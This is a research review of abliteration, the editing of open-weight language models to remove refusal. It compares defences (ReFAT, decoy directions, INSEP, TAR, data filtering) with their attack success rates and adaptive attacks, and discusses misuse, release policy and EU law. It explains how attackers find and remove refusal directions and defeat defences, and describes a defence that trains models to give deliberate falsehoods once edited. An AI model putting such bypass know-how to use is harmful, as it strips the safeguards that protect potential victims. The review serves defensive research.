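Removing refusal can cost a model some of its arithmetic or coding, but rarely enough to make the edited model useless. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change a model before release so that its refusal is harder to remove. A common objection is that no such defence can work once the weights are public. The argument has five premises:

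1. Anyone who holds the weights can change every parameter, offline and as often as they like.
2. They can remove refusal and keep most of the model's ability.
3. Each attempt is cheap, and they can check whether it worked.
4. Once one attempt succeeds, other people can copy the edited file.
5. The developer cannot recall or patch the copies.

If all five hold, a defence can delay a compliant version but can't prevent one, because the developer has to settle on one set of weights and everyone else can study them for as long as they like before responding.

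### How well the premises hold

By definition, anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can change any of its parameters, but they still need to know which changes to make. A model with 8 billion parameters allows far too many changes to try at random, so attackers need a guide, such as a difference in means or the score from a search. Several defences try to make that guide misleading.

Whether an edit can remove refusal without making the model less capable depends on the model and the edit. Most of Young's 2026 edits lowered benchmark performance by a few points at most, but one edit of the newer Gemma model lowered it by more than 20. If a defence made losses of that size normal, people could still remove refusal, but the resulting model would be much weaker.

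Trying to remove refusal from a moderately sized model takes little computing time. Young's searches on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes with direction-based methods and 81 minutes with ARA, the optimisation-based method, on one data-centre processor. A defence that made the search ten times longer would annoy a hobbyist but wouldn't stop a well-funded group. After an attempt, anyone can see whether the model still refuses, but a person who has to ask how to do something dangerous may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

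Because people can copy a successful edit, a defence has to hold against the most capable attacker and not just the average one. Suppose 100 groups try independently, and each has a 5% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

Cutting each group's chance of success to 0.1% would lower the chance that at least one succeeds to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people share tools and results. Still, a defence that stops 19 out of 20 attackers may do little to keep an edited copy off the internet.

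Developers cannot recall released copies of a model, which also limits when they can add a defence. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) assume in their tests that the attacker has only the hardened model. This is realistic if the developer hardens the model before its first release, but not for a model like Llama 3, whose original weights are already public, because an attacker can edit those instead.

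The premises are strong reasons not to promise that refusal will survive editing. They are weaker objections to a defence that aims only to make the edit harder or the edited model worse. They concern only refusal, and none implies that the edited model contains dangerous knowledge.

### Training with the direction removed

The first evidence that jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal came from one small model and one jailbreak suffix. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found the same weakening with four kinds of jailbreak prompt on three models. When they restored the signal to its usual level, most of the jailbreaks stopped working. They reasoned that a model trained to refuse without this signal should resist both jailbreak prompts and direct removal of the signal.

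Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removes the refusal direction from its activations during part of the training. This forces the model to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. Since training also changes the direction, the team recalculated it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also trained on ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

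Yu and colleagues tested the models on 400 harmful requests. Removing the direction from Llama-3-8B succeeded 53.3% of the time before ReFAT and 10.4% afterwards. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, changed by less than a point on all three. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered Llama's rate only to 50.8%, so most of the improvement came from removing the direction during training rather than from the extra examples of refusal.

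The attacker in this test removed the direction while the model ran. Projecting a direction out of the activations at every layer has the same effect as projecting it out of the weights, so this does not by itself weaken the test. The bigger limitation is that the attacker used almost the same operation that the model had been trained against.

This kind of training may fail to spread refusal over more directions as hoped. Young cites a study of one 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it about as concentrated as before. An attacker could presumably find it again by searching that layer.

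*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter version of the training, which disables all the refusal mechanisms found so far while teaching the model a new one. A model with several working mechanisms could lose its main refusal signal and still decline harmful requests. But the training can disable only the mechanisms its designers have identified, and an attacker may find a weakness that all the mechanisms share.

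### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that the stock phrases in ordinary refusals concentrate the refusal signal and make it easy to isolate. They had GPT-4o write 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 harmless examples.

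All three models refused every test request before the edit. The table compares them with the ordinary versions after removal of one direction.

| Model | Refusal after edit, ordinary version | Refusal after edit, longer refusals | MMLU before and after edit, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

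Refusal fell by at most 9.1 points in the defended models, which had longer refusals, and by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary ones. Two of the defended models also lost about five points on MMLU, while their ordinary versions lost about one after the same edit. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that directions that removed more refusal from the defended models generally did more damage. A defence would need to have this effect to undermine the premise that refusal can be removed separately from ability.

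The refusal rates may be somewhat too high. The judge model labelled replies safe or unsafe, so it could have counted gibberish as a refusal. About 11% of the edited Llama model's replies were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all of these as refusals, the model's true refusal rate would be about 82%, still four times the ordinary version's.

The limited attack used in the test is a greater concern. The researchers tried many candidate directions and kept the one that removed the most refusal without making the model too incoherent, but they removed only one at a time. The test doesn't show whether refusal would survive if an attacker removed several directions, or used a method like ARA that doesn't search for a direction.

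### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Muhamed and colleagues leave refusal where it is and disrupt the comparison of harmful and harmless prompts that attackers use to find it. They rewrite a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. When a request produces a strong refusal signal, these neurons add a much larger signal in a perpendicular direction. This decoy accounts for most of the difference that attackers measure between the two sets of prompts.

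Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the decoy direction is (0, 1). Without the decoy, the difference in means might be (1, 0), and an edit would remove everything along the refusal direction. With a decoy ten times as strong, the difference is (1, 10), which becomes about (0.1, 0.995) after division by its length. If another component of the model writes (4, 0) to the residual stream, the edited version of that component writes

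$$(4, 0) - 0.398 \times (0.0995,\ 0.995) \approx (3.96,\ -0.40)$$

It keeps 99% of its refusal signal, and the attacker has mostly removed the decoy.

The team also proved a limit on how far the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal. For a single direction, it is

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\text{size of the refusal part of the difference}}{\text{size of the whole difference}}$$

In the example, this limit is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. A stronger decoy makes the limit smaller. The limit applies to one fixed comparison, so it gives no guarantee once an attacker changes the model and compares the prompts again.

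On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoys reduced the success rate of standard removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. Heretic's success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%, counting only the most successful of its 200 edits. Random decoys reduced the success rate of standard removal only to 72.3%, so the result depends on optimising the decoys for each model. This optimisation takes about two minutes per configuration on one data-centre processor, compared with one to 15 hours for the trained defences the team tested. Standard removal also succeeded less than 10% of the time on defended models from five other families.

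A different way to spoil the estimate is to make the two sets of prompts look alike along the refusal direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a paper from J.P. Morgan, measure how far apart they are with

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $m$ is the mean position of a set of prompts along the direction and $v$ is its variance. If the harmful prompts average 6, the harmless ones average 1, and both variances are 1, then $d$ is 25/2 = 12.5. If training moves the harmful mean to 2 and raises both variances to 2, $d$ falls to 1/4.

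Training could make $d$ small just by making the model stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent this, the training also penalises the model for departing from the original's refusals and ordinary answers. The model then has to base its refusals on something that the difference in means no longer captures. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence reduced the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.80 to 0.05 after a difference-in-means edit and from 0.85 to 0.17 after Heretic's edit.

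A low harm score can also come from a model that no longer works. Brugere and colleagues retested Truong's refusal aliases, which likewise disguise the signal. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the aliases reduced the harm score to 0.007, but only 17% of the model's replies answered the question.

### Tamper resistance built for fine-tuning

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Much of the earlier work assumed that attackers would fine-tune the model. One defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model if it still tends to refuse afterwards. Another, SEAM, sets the weights so that training the model on harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

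Abliteration involves no training on harmful answers, so it never triggers SEAM's penalty. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested weight edits against both defences on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark of harmful requests | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85% | 73% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 97% | 96% | 62% |
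| HarmBench | 97% | 93% | 33% |

SEAM made little difference on two of the benchmarks. TAR helped considerably on BeaverTails and AdvBench, but its HarmBench result is harder to interpret. Before any attack, the model trained with TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model, and the edit raised its rate only to 33%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 77% for what it describes as the same search.

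Young's review gives this paper's success rates as 79% to 98% against the defences and 99% without them. That range is higher than the rates in the table, especially for TAR, and makes the defences look more uniformly ineffective than they were. The table's rates are also best cases for the attacker. With a single edit chosen in advance, success against SEAM was 84% on AdvBench but only 8% on HarmBench.

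Kuo and colleagues propose adding simulated abliteration to the training, and report that this lowers the success of the attacks they tested by 10% to 20%. They conclude more broadly that a safeguard that suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place has to block every way of restoring those answers, because someone who fails with fine-tuning can try another method.

### Attackers who adapt

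An adaptive attacker knows which defence a model has and adjusts to it. Muhamed and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against a standard removal of refusal, against Heretic, and against an attacker who could adapt for up to eight rounds. Two of the defences, circuit breakers and RepBend, train a model to change how it represents harmful material internally. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

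| Defence | Standard removal | Heretic, best of 200 edits | Adaptive attacker, worst round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | Not given |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

Heretic's search got past ReFAT almost as often as it got past the undefended model, although the standard removal usually failed. Testing only the standard removal would suggest that all four defences work. The fall from 53% to 10% that Yu and colleagues reported is consistent with this, because they tested a different attack, but it doesn't show how well ReFAT resists abliteration in general.

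RepBend did best overall, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded more than half the time. The attacks also damaged the models, so they no longer produced a compliant model of nearly the original quality. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, the undefended model scored 7.89. By the eighth round, the model with decoys had fallen to 5.82 and the one with ReFAT to 4.01.

The 18% and 65% results for decoys come from different versions of the defence. The first concentrates on protecting one direction, and the second spreads its decoys more widely. Spreading them weakens the protection against a simple attack. In a separate test, the success rate of a one-direction attack rose from 10% to 27% as the number of decoy groups rose from one to four. A developer must choose a version before release, and an attacker can then choose a method.

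Brugere and colleagues ran a wider comparison, with seven defences and five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. To avoid rewarding broken models, they multiplied three quantities:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \text{worst behaviour measure} \times \text{share of MMLU retained}$$

The behaviour measures are the shares of replies that are coherent, that answer the question, and that don't wrongly refuse a harmless request. Suppose a defence reduces harm to 0.01 and keeps all of the model's MMLU score, but makes the model refuse 86% of harmless requests. The defended model scores 0.99 × 0.14 × 1 ≈ 0.14, lower than a typical undefended model. Latent adversarial training, a broader safety method, had roughly this result on a small Llama model.

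Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight models, and ReFAT did so on five. Averaged over the models, INSEP scored 0.80, circuit breakers 0.56 and the undefended models 0.47. This is the broadest evidence for any defence against abliteration, but it comes from INSEP's designers, who selected its training data partly by testing alternatives and ran the other defences at their published settings. When they tuned the other defences, most improved, and the best reached 0.763 on Qwen2.5-7B. INSEP still scored 0.776 on that model against the most damaging of the five attacks.

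The contrast prompts in these attacks largely overlapped with the prompts used in INSEP's training, which probably made the attacks easier to resist. Brugere and colleagues didn't test the defence against fine-tuning or against an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. They say their method makes attacks take more effort but "is not an impossibility result against every attacker".

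Neither comparison lists ARA among its attacks. Decoys and INSEP both spoil the estimate of a direction, and ARA doesn't estimate one. ARA could still struggle if the defence has also changed how the model's components respond to harmful requests, but nobody can tell from the direction-based tests whether it would. Young recommends testing any such defence against both families of edit, with repeated searches, prompts from several sources and at least two judges. He cites Qi and colleagues, who found that small changes to an attack can reverse a claim that a safeguard is durable.

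### False answers after the edit

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) accepts that people will remove refusal and tries to change how the edited model behaves. The training simulates the attack and teaches the model behaviour that appears only afterwards. The released model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones much as before. Once someone removes its refusal, it answers most hazardous requests with convincing falsehoods, according to Young's summary. Seven models met the study's criteria, and an eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, did not.

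This approach exploits the fact that attackers can't always check their results. Heretic counts refusals, so it would record a fluent false answer as a success. Someone without expertise might not notice the error either. An expert could notice it, or could compare the answers with another model's, and would then know to look for an edit that also removes the false answers.

Training a model to give false answers is risky because a person who follows wrong instructions for handling a dangerous chemical might hurt themselves or people nearby. Researchers and security teams who use edited models for legitimate work would also have to wonder which answers the developer had trained to be wrong.

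### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model, so the model can provide it once the defence fails. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data still limits what the model can provide after abliteration.

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a multi-stage filter to find text related to biological threats, and pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times what existing post-training defences withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

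Fine-tuning on new text is much more demanding than abliteration. The attacker has to find the material that filtering removed and pay for the training, and someone who can collect and select hundreds of millions of tokens on biological threats may already have much of the expertise they wanted from the model. Filtering therefore makes attempts more difficult and expensive, which defences of refusal have hardly done.

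*Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The experiments also used small models and stand-in questions about biology instead of real attempts to make a weapon. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science left in its training data.

Filtering doesn't always work this well, and the version used on gpt-oss was ineffective. A related approach, safety pretraining, combines filtering with other safety measures during pretraining. Young cites a study of one 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the full safety-pretraining recipe resisted abliteration best. A result from one small model doesn't show that the approach would work at the size of current releases.

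A filtered model may also be worse at recognising malicious use. If it has learned nothing about a dangerous pathogen, it may treat a request to grow it as routine laboratory work. The problem is worse if the user supplies a document with the missing details, because the model then has the instructions without the background needed to recognise that they are dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, but this doesn't solve the problem, since a model can't represent a danger it has never learned about.

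Weakening a model's ability to recognise harm matters little if the aim is to limit what an edited model can do, because once a user has removed refusal, that ability no longer protects anyone from that user. It matters more for a hosted service or an unedited download, where recognising harm still leads to refusal, and for content moderation. A developer could try to teach the model which subjects are dangerous without including the technical details, although some subjects are hard to describe usefully without them.

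Filtering is also less suitable for some kinds of misuse. Hazardous biology appears in a fairly small, recognisable body of text, but finding a security flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. In *Willing but Unable*, the abliterated models' success at inserting flaws into programs depended on their size, which suggests that it relied on general coding ability. A developer can't remove that ability and still sell a good programming assistant. Fraud and harassment need even less specialised knowledge, since any model that can write persuasive emails can also write dishonest ones.

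## What can be controlled after release, and who should decide

When neither data filtering nor trained refusal can prevent misuse, protection has to come from the developers who choose what to publish, the companies that host the files or run the models, governments, and the potential targets. How much to ask of each depends partly on how much harm edited models do, and the evidence on that is limited.

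### Evidence of misuse

Edited models are easy to get. People have downloaded them millions of times, and a paying customer can use one through a website. It's much less clear how often people use them to hurt anyone.

NPR's report, carried by WXXI News, gives three anecdotes. Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get round a model's guardrails. Another user recommended Heretic, according to research by the security company Alice.

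Pornography is legal in many countries, so the first anecdote describes misuse only if the material showed children, or real people who hadn't agreed to it. The chat-room claim could be a boast, and "uncensored" also covers models that people have altered in other ways. The forum exchange suggests that some criminals know about the tool, but not that the person who asked went on to use it. We don't know whether an edited model helped someone commit a crime they couldn't have committed otherwise in any of the three cases.

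Misuse of closed models is better documented, perhaps because the companies that run them keep records. Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over a deadly shooting at Florida State University, where the suspect allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. No company has a record of what someone does with an edited model at home, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that edited models do little harm. The Florida case also shows why the harm added by abliteration is hard to estimate, since people may already get help from models that still have their refusals.

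A more serious incident occurred in South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The US House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, an open model was involved in real harm. That wouldn't show that anyone had abliterated the model, since it may have complied without an edit.

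### The demonstration in Congress

On 22 April 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried models without refusals in a closed-door session held by the House Homeland Security Committee and NCITE, the counterterrorism centre in Omaha. The organisers used American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. The committee reprinted Politico's account of the session as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

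NCITE gave reporters a comparison in which users asked a model with safeguards and an abliterated model to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the abliterated model gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and told reporters that it answered in under three seconds.

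The session was good evidence that such models exist and that a legislator can use one without training. It did not test whether the plans would work or whether they contained more than someone could find with a search engine. Because the organisers withheld the models' names, outsiders can't tell whether the two models compared were versions of the same one. If they weren't, the edit may not explain all of the difference between their answers. NCITE (2026) describes the models in the live session as "uncensored", so some of them may not have been abliterated.

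Even so, committee members said the demonstration had made regulation seem more urgent, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said afterwards that AI needed guardrails and that Congress should work with industry on them. But if the guardrails are trained refusals, they are what someone had removed from the abliterated models. Training the original models to refuse more often would probably have changed little about what he saw.

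### Tools, power and untrained users

A security tester checking whether a client's staff would fall for a phishing email needs a model that will write one. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Researchers also need edited models to study refusal, and Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3 to find out what attackers could do with it.

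SC Media reports that some security firms value uncensored models for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. The preference for fine-tuning is understandable, because edited models did worse than the originals on some security tasks. A police force or a large security firm could also make its own edit, or arrange special access with a developer. Independent researchers and hobbyists have fewer alternatives to a public download.

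Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told NPR that AI is an information processing and retrieval system, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because models are tools. He also argues that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a stifling intellectual climate. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he thinks the existing power structure will last forever.

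The argument about power is strongest where a refusal protects nobody. Some Chinese models avoid politically sensitive questions, and a user who removes that behaviour is escaping censorship. The argument is weaker for instructions that could help one person kill many others, because wider access to them also gives a few people power over everyone else. The answer can differ between the two cases because an editor can remove some refusals and keep others, as Hadetskyi and colleagues showed with Kimi K2.

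The comparison with a search engine also leaves out the encouragement a model can give. Hunter told NPR that this worries him more than the information does, because some abliterated models respond to a plan for violence with bubbly enthusiasm. He imagines a model leading someone with no other social connections further down a dark path. His concern is plausible, but it rests on demonstrations he saw, not on a study of people who used the models.

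According to *The Irish Times*, Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the *Financial Times* that removing safety features once took a more informed and persistent person but is now much easier for the average person. That seems right about the editing, but how much easier it becomes to cause harm depends largely on the task. An untrained person can use a fluent scam script immediately, but would still need materials and practical skill to follow a laboratory procedure.

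### How far open models trail closed ones

An edited model is only about as dangerous as the original would be without its refusals, so the danger grows as open models improve. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its earlier measurement had found a gap of three months, or 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025.

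The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the gap would be nearly eight months rather than four. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions can perform worse than the original.

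The gap also varies by task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The two bodies tested the version on Moonshot's servers, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. An attacker in that test would therefore have been limited by the model's ability, and removing its refusals would have added little.

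By September, another open model had come much closer to the frontier on a different cyber task. The House committee reports that an American developer found GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concludes that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The developer's finding doesn't contradict the Kimi K3 result, since building an exploit is only one part of attacking a network.

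Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January. If open models lag four months behind, one gains it in May, and somebody can publish an edited copy within days. Trained refusal barely extends the lag, so defenders have about four months to prepare. Even if the lag stays constant, edited models become more capable as frontier models improve.

### Testing as if refusal were gone

Google told the *Financial Times* that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its own open models rigorously before launch. The first point is fair, since researchers have edited models from every major open developer. The value of the evaluations depends on whether Google also tests a version of each model with refusal removed.

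OpenAI took the second approach with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open models had often estimated harm from the rate at which the model refused unsafe prompts. An attacker can change that rate, so it is a poor guide to what people could do with the weights.

The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions. They then trained the model in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity, which goes further than abliteration.

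The model altered for biology had a web browser, and its training data included laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would have missed this ability. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training on that task.

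In cybersecurity, by contrast, removing the released model's refusals made no difference because it had never refused the test tasks. Extra training helped only slightly. In five simulated networks, every version scored zero unless the team gave it hints.

According to OpenAI, its safety advisory group concluded that the altered model didn't reach the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test but one, where it did one point better. Other open models already came close to the released gpt-oss on most of the tests, so OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a small risk.

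Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can call its own contribution small while the total risk becomes large. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their comparison with o3 is already dated. On Epoch's index, o3 scores 147.3 and gpt-oss-120b 140.8, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The index measures general ability, not biology, but it suggests that a leading open model would now be harder to describe as "below o3".

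A developer that can't spend a million dollars on such a study could still abliterate its own model, which is far cheaper, and repeat its dangerous-capability tests. These tests wouldn't show what an attacker could do later with new training or better tools, but they would be much more informative than a refusal rate. The main weakness is that the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and profits from the release. An outside laboratory can check the results, but only after the model is public, unless the developer shares the weights early.

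### Withholding or staging the weights

A developer that finds a serious danger in a model can decline to release it. A person close to Meta told the *Financial Times* that the company doesn't release versions it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. If trained refusal counted as a sufficient mitigation, that policy would offer little protection, because someone could remove the refusal by editing the model's weights.

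The clearest examples of withholding come from closed models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers, according to Anews. A company that keeps the weights can widen access gradually and restrict it again if something goes wrong.

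Staged release is much harder with open weights. A developer could give the weights to selected researchers first and use their findings to decide whether to publish, but one leaked copy would end the staged release. The developer could also check the identity of everyone who downloads the model, and under EU rules it could still call the licence open source, provided the checks don't unfairly discriminate. But the same rules require an open-source licence to let users share the model, so someone who passed the check could legally give a copy to someone who hadn't.

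Withholding a model also leaves other developers free to release similar ones. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and five months later anyone could download a model that matched it at building exploits. The delay still helped if defenders used it to fix software.

### Hosting sites and hosted services

After release, a hosting site can remove an edited model or restrict who downloads it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by NPR, Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Most abliterated models don't fit that description neatly, because the edit removes refusals in general, and a security tester and a criminal can use the same file.

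GitHub faces a similar problem one step earlier, because it hosts Heretic's code. It told the *Financial Times* that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but permits code that people could use to develop malware because such code has "educational value" and benefits the security community. This position is long-standing in computer security, where defenders learn by studying attacks. Heretic is less directly connected to an attack than most malware is, because it produces a model that might or might not help with one. But a user learns very little by typing two instructions into an automatic tool, so the educational argument is a better reason to share the code and the research behind it than to make the tool so easy to use.

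Removing files from the best-known sites would still leave copies elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool publicly available even if platforms such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

A company that sells access to an edited model has more control, because it can verify customers, keep records and close accounts. The startup Abliteration, which launched without robust identity checks, says it is working on preventing violence, according to SC Media. Governments could require identity checks and might start with the largest models, which few people can run at home. Customers who need secrecy could still run smaller models on their own machines or use a service in a more permissive country.

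### Protecting the targets

Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses. When a software company fixes a flaw, exploits for it stop working on every computer that installs the update, whether an edited model, a closed model or a person wrote them.

Access to stronger closed models may give defenders an advantage here. At a June hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles, said a developer had judged its most advanced model too dangerous to release and had shared it with roughly 50 large companies so they could find and fix flaws before adversaries did. If open models catch up in a few months, those companies have that long to act.

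Even after someone finds a flaw, a hospital or small water utility may take far longer than a few months to install the update, and it probably isn't among the 50 companies. Ogles said he would watch how CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, uses early access to models to produce practical guidance for operators of critical infrastructure.

Biological threats need different measures. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in technologies that make society resilient to them. An attacker who has instructions still needs materials, so suppliers can check who is buying them. Fraud and harassment are harder to block this way because they require only a phone or an email account.

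### European law

The EU's AI Act is the main law that applies directly to the developers of open models. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on providers of those with "systemic risk", including open ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft.

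A provider of an open model without systemic risk has far fewer obligations. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it is exempt from most documentation duties. None of these obligations concern whether the model refuses harmful requests or how easily someone could remove its refusals.

Much therefore depends on which models count. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training, a measure of the total arithmetic involved. Epoch AI has estimated this figure for several models:

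| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The three open models score far above GPT-4 and used roughly a quarter of its compute, but only GPT-4 exceeds the threshold. Newer and larger open models may exceed it too. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so the open models in the table aren't necessarily exempt.

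A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category, but the European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, rejects arguments that rely on mitigations. So a developer can't avoid the extra duties by pointing out that it trained the model to refuse.

The July 2025 guidelines also cover people who modify someone else's model. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a change that uses one third of the original model's training compute.

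Abliteration comes nowhere near this. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, so a third is about 700,000 hours. Anthropic's edit of the lighter GLM-5.3, an unusually expensive one, took 2,200 hours, or 0.3% of that. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the lowest substitute threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP. Even at $10^{15}$ operations per second, about the peak speed of an H100, the edit would use

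$$2{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is less than a quarter of the substitute threshold, so a person who abliterates a model and uploads it is very unlikely to become its provider under the compute criterion.

The criterion is only indicative, so there is still room for argument. Removing refusal from a model with systemic risk could change that risk considerably while using almost no compute. The European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But it also says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so someone who shares an edited model as a hobby might also fall outside the law.

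Treating such a person as a provider would achieve little in most cases. The documentation duties for a modified model cover only the modification, so if the model is not classed as having systemic risk, the person might have to do little more than describe a few hundred contrast prompts. If it is, they would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, which an anonymous uploader is unlikely to do.

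The original developer is more practical to regulate. The European Commission justifies its compute threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk. But a developer can easily foresee abliteration, since people routinely do it to new open models, sometimes within hours of release. By the Commission's reasoning, a provider of an open model with systemic risk should include an abliterated version in its risk assessment.

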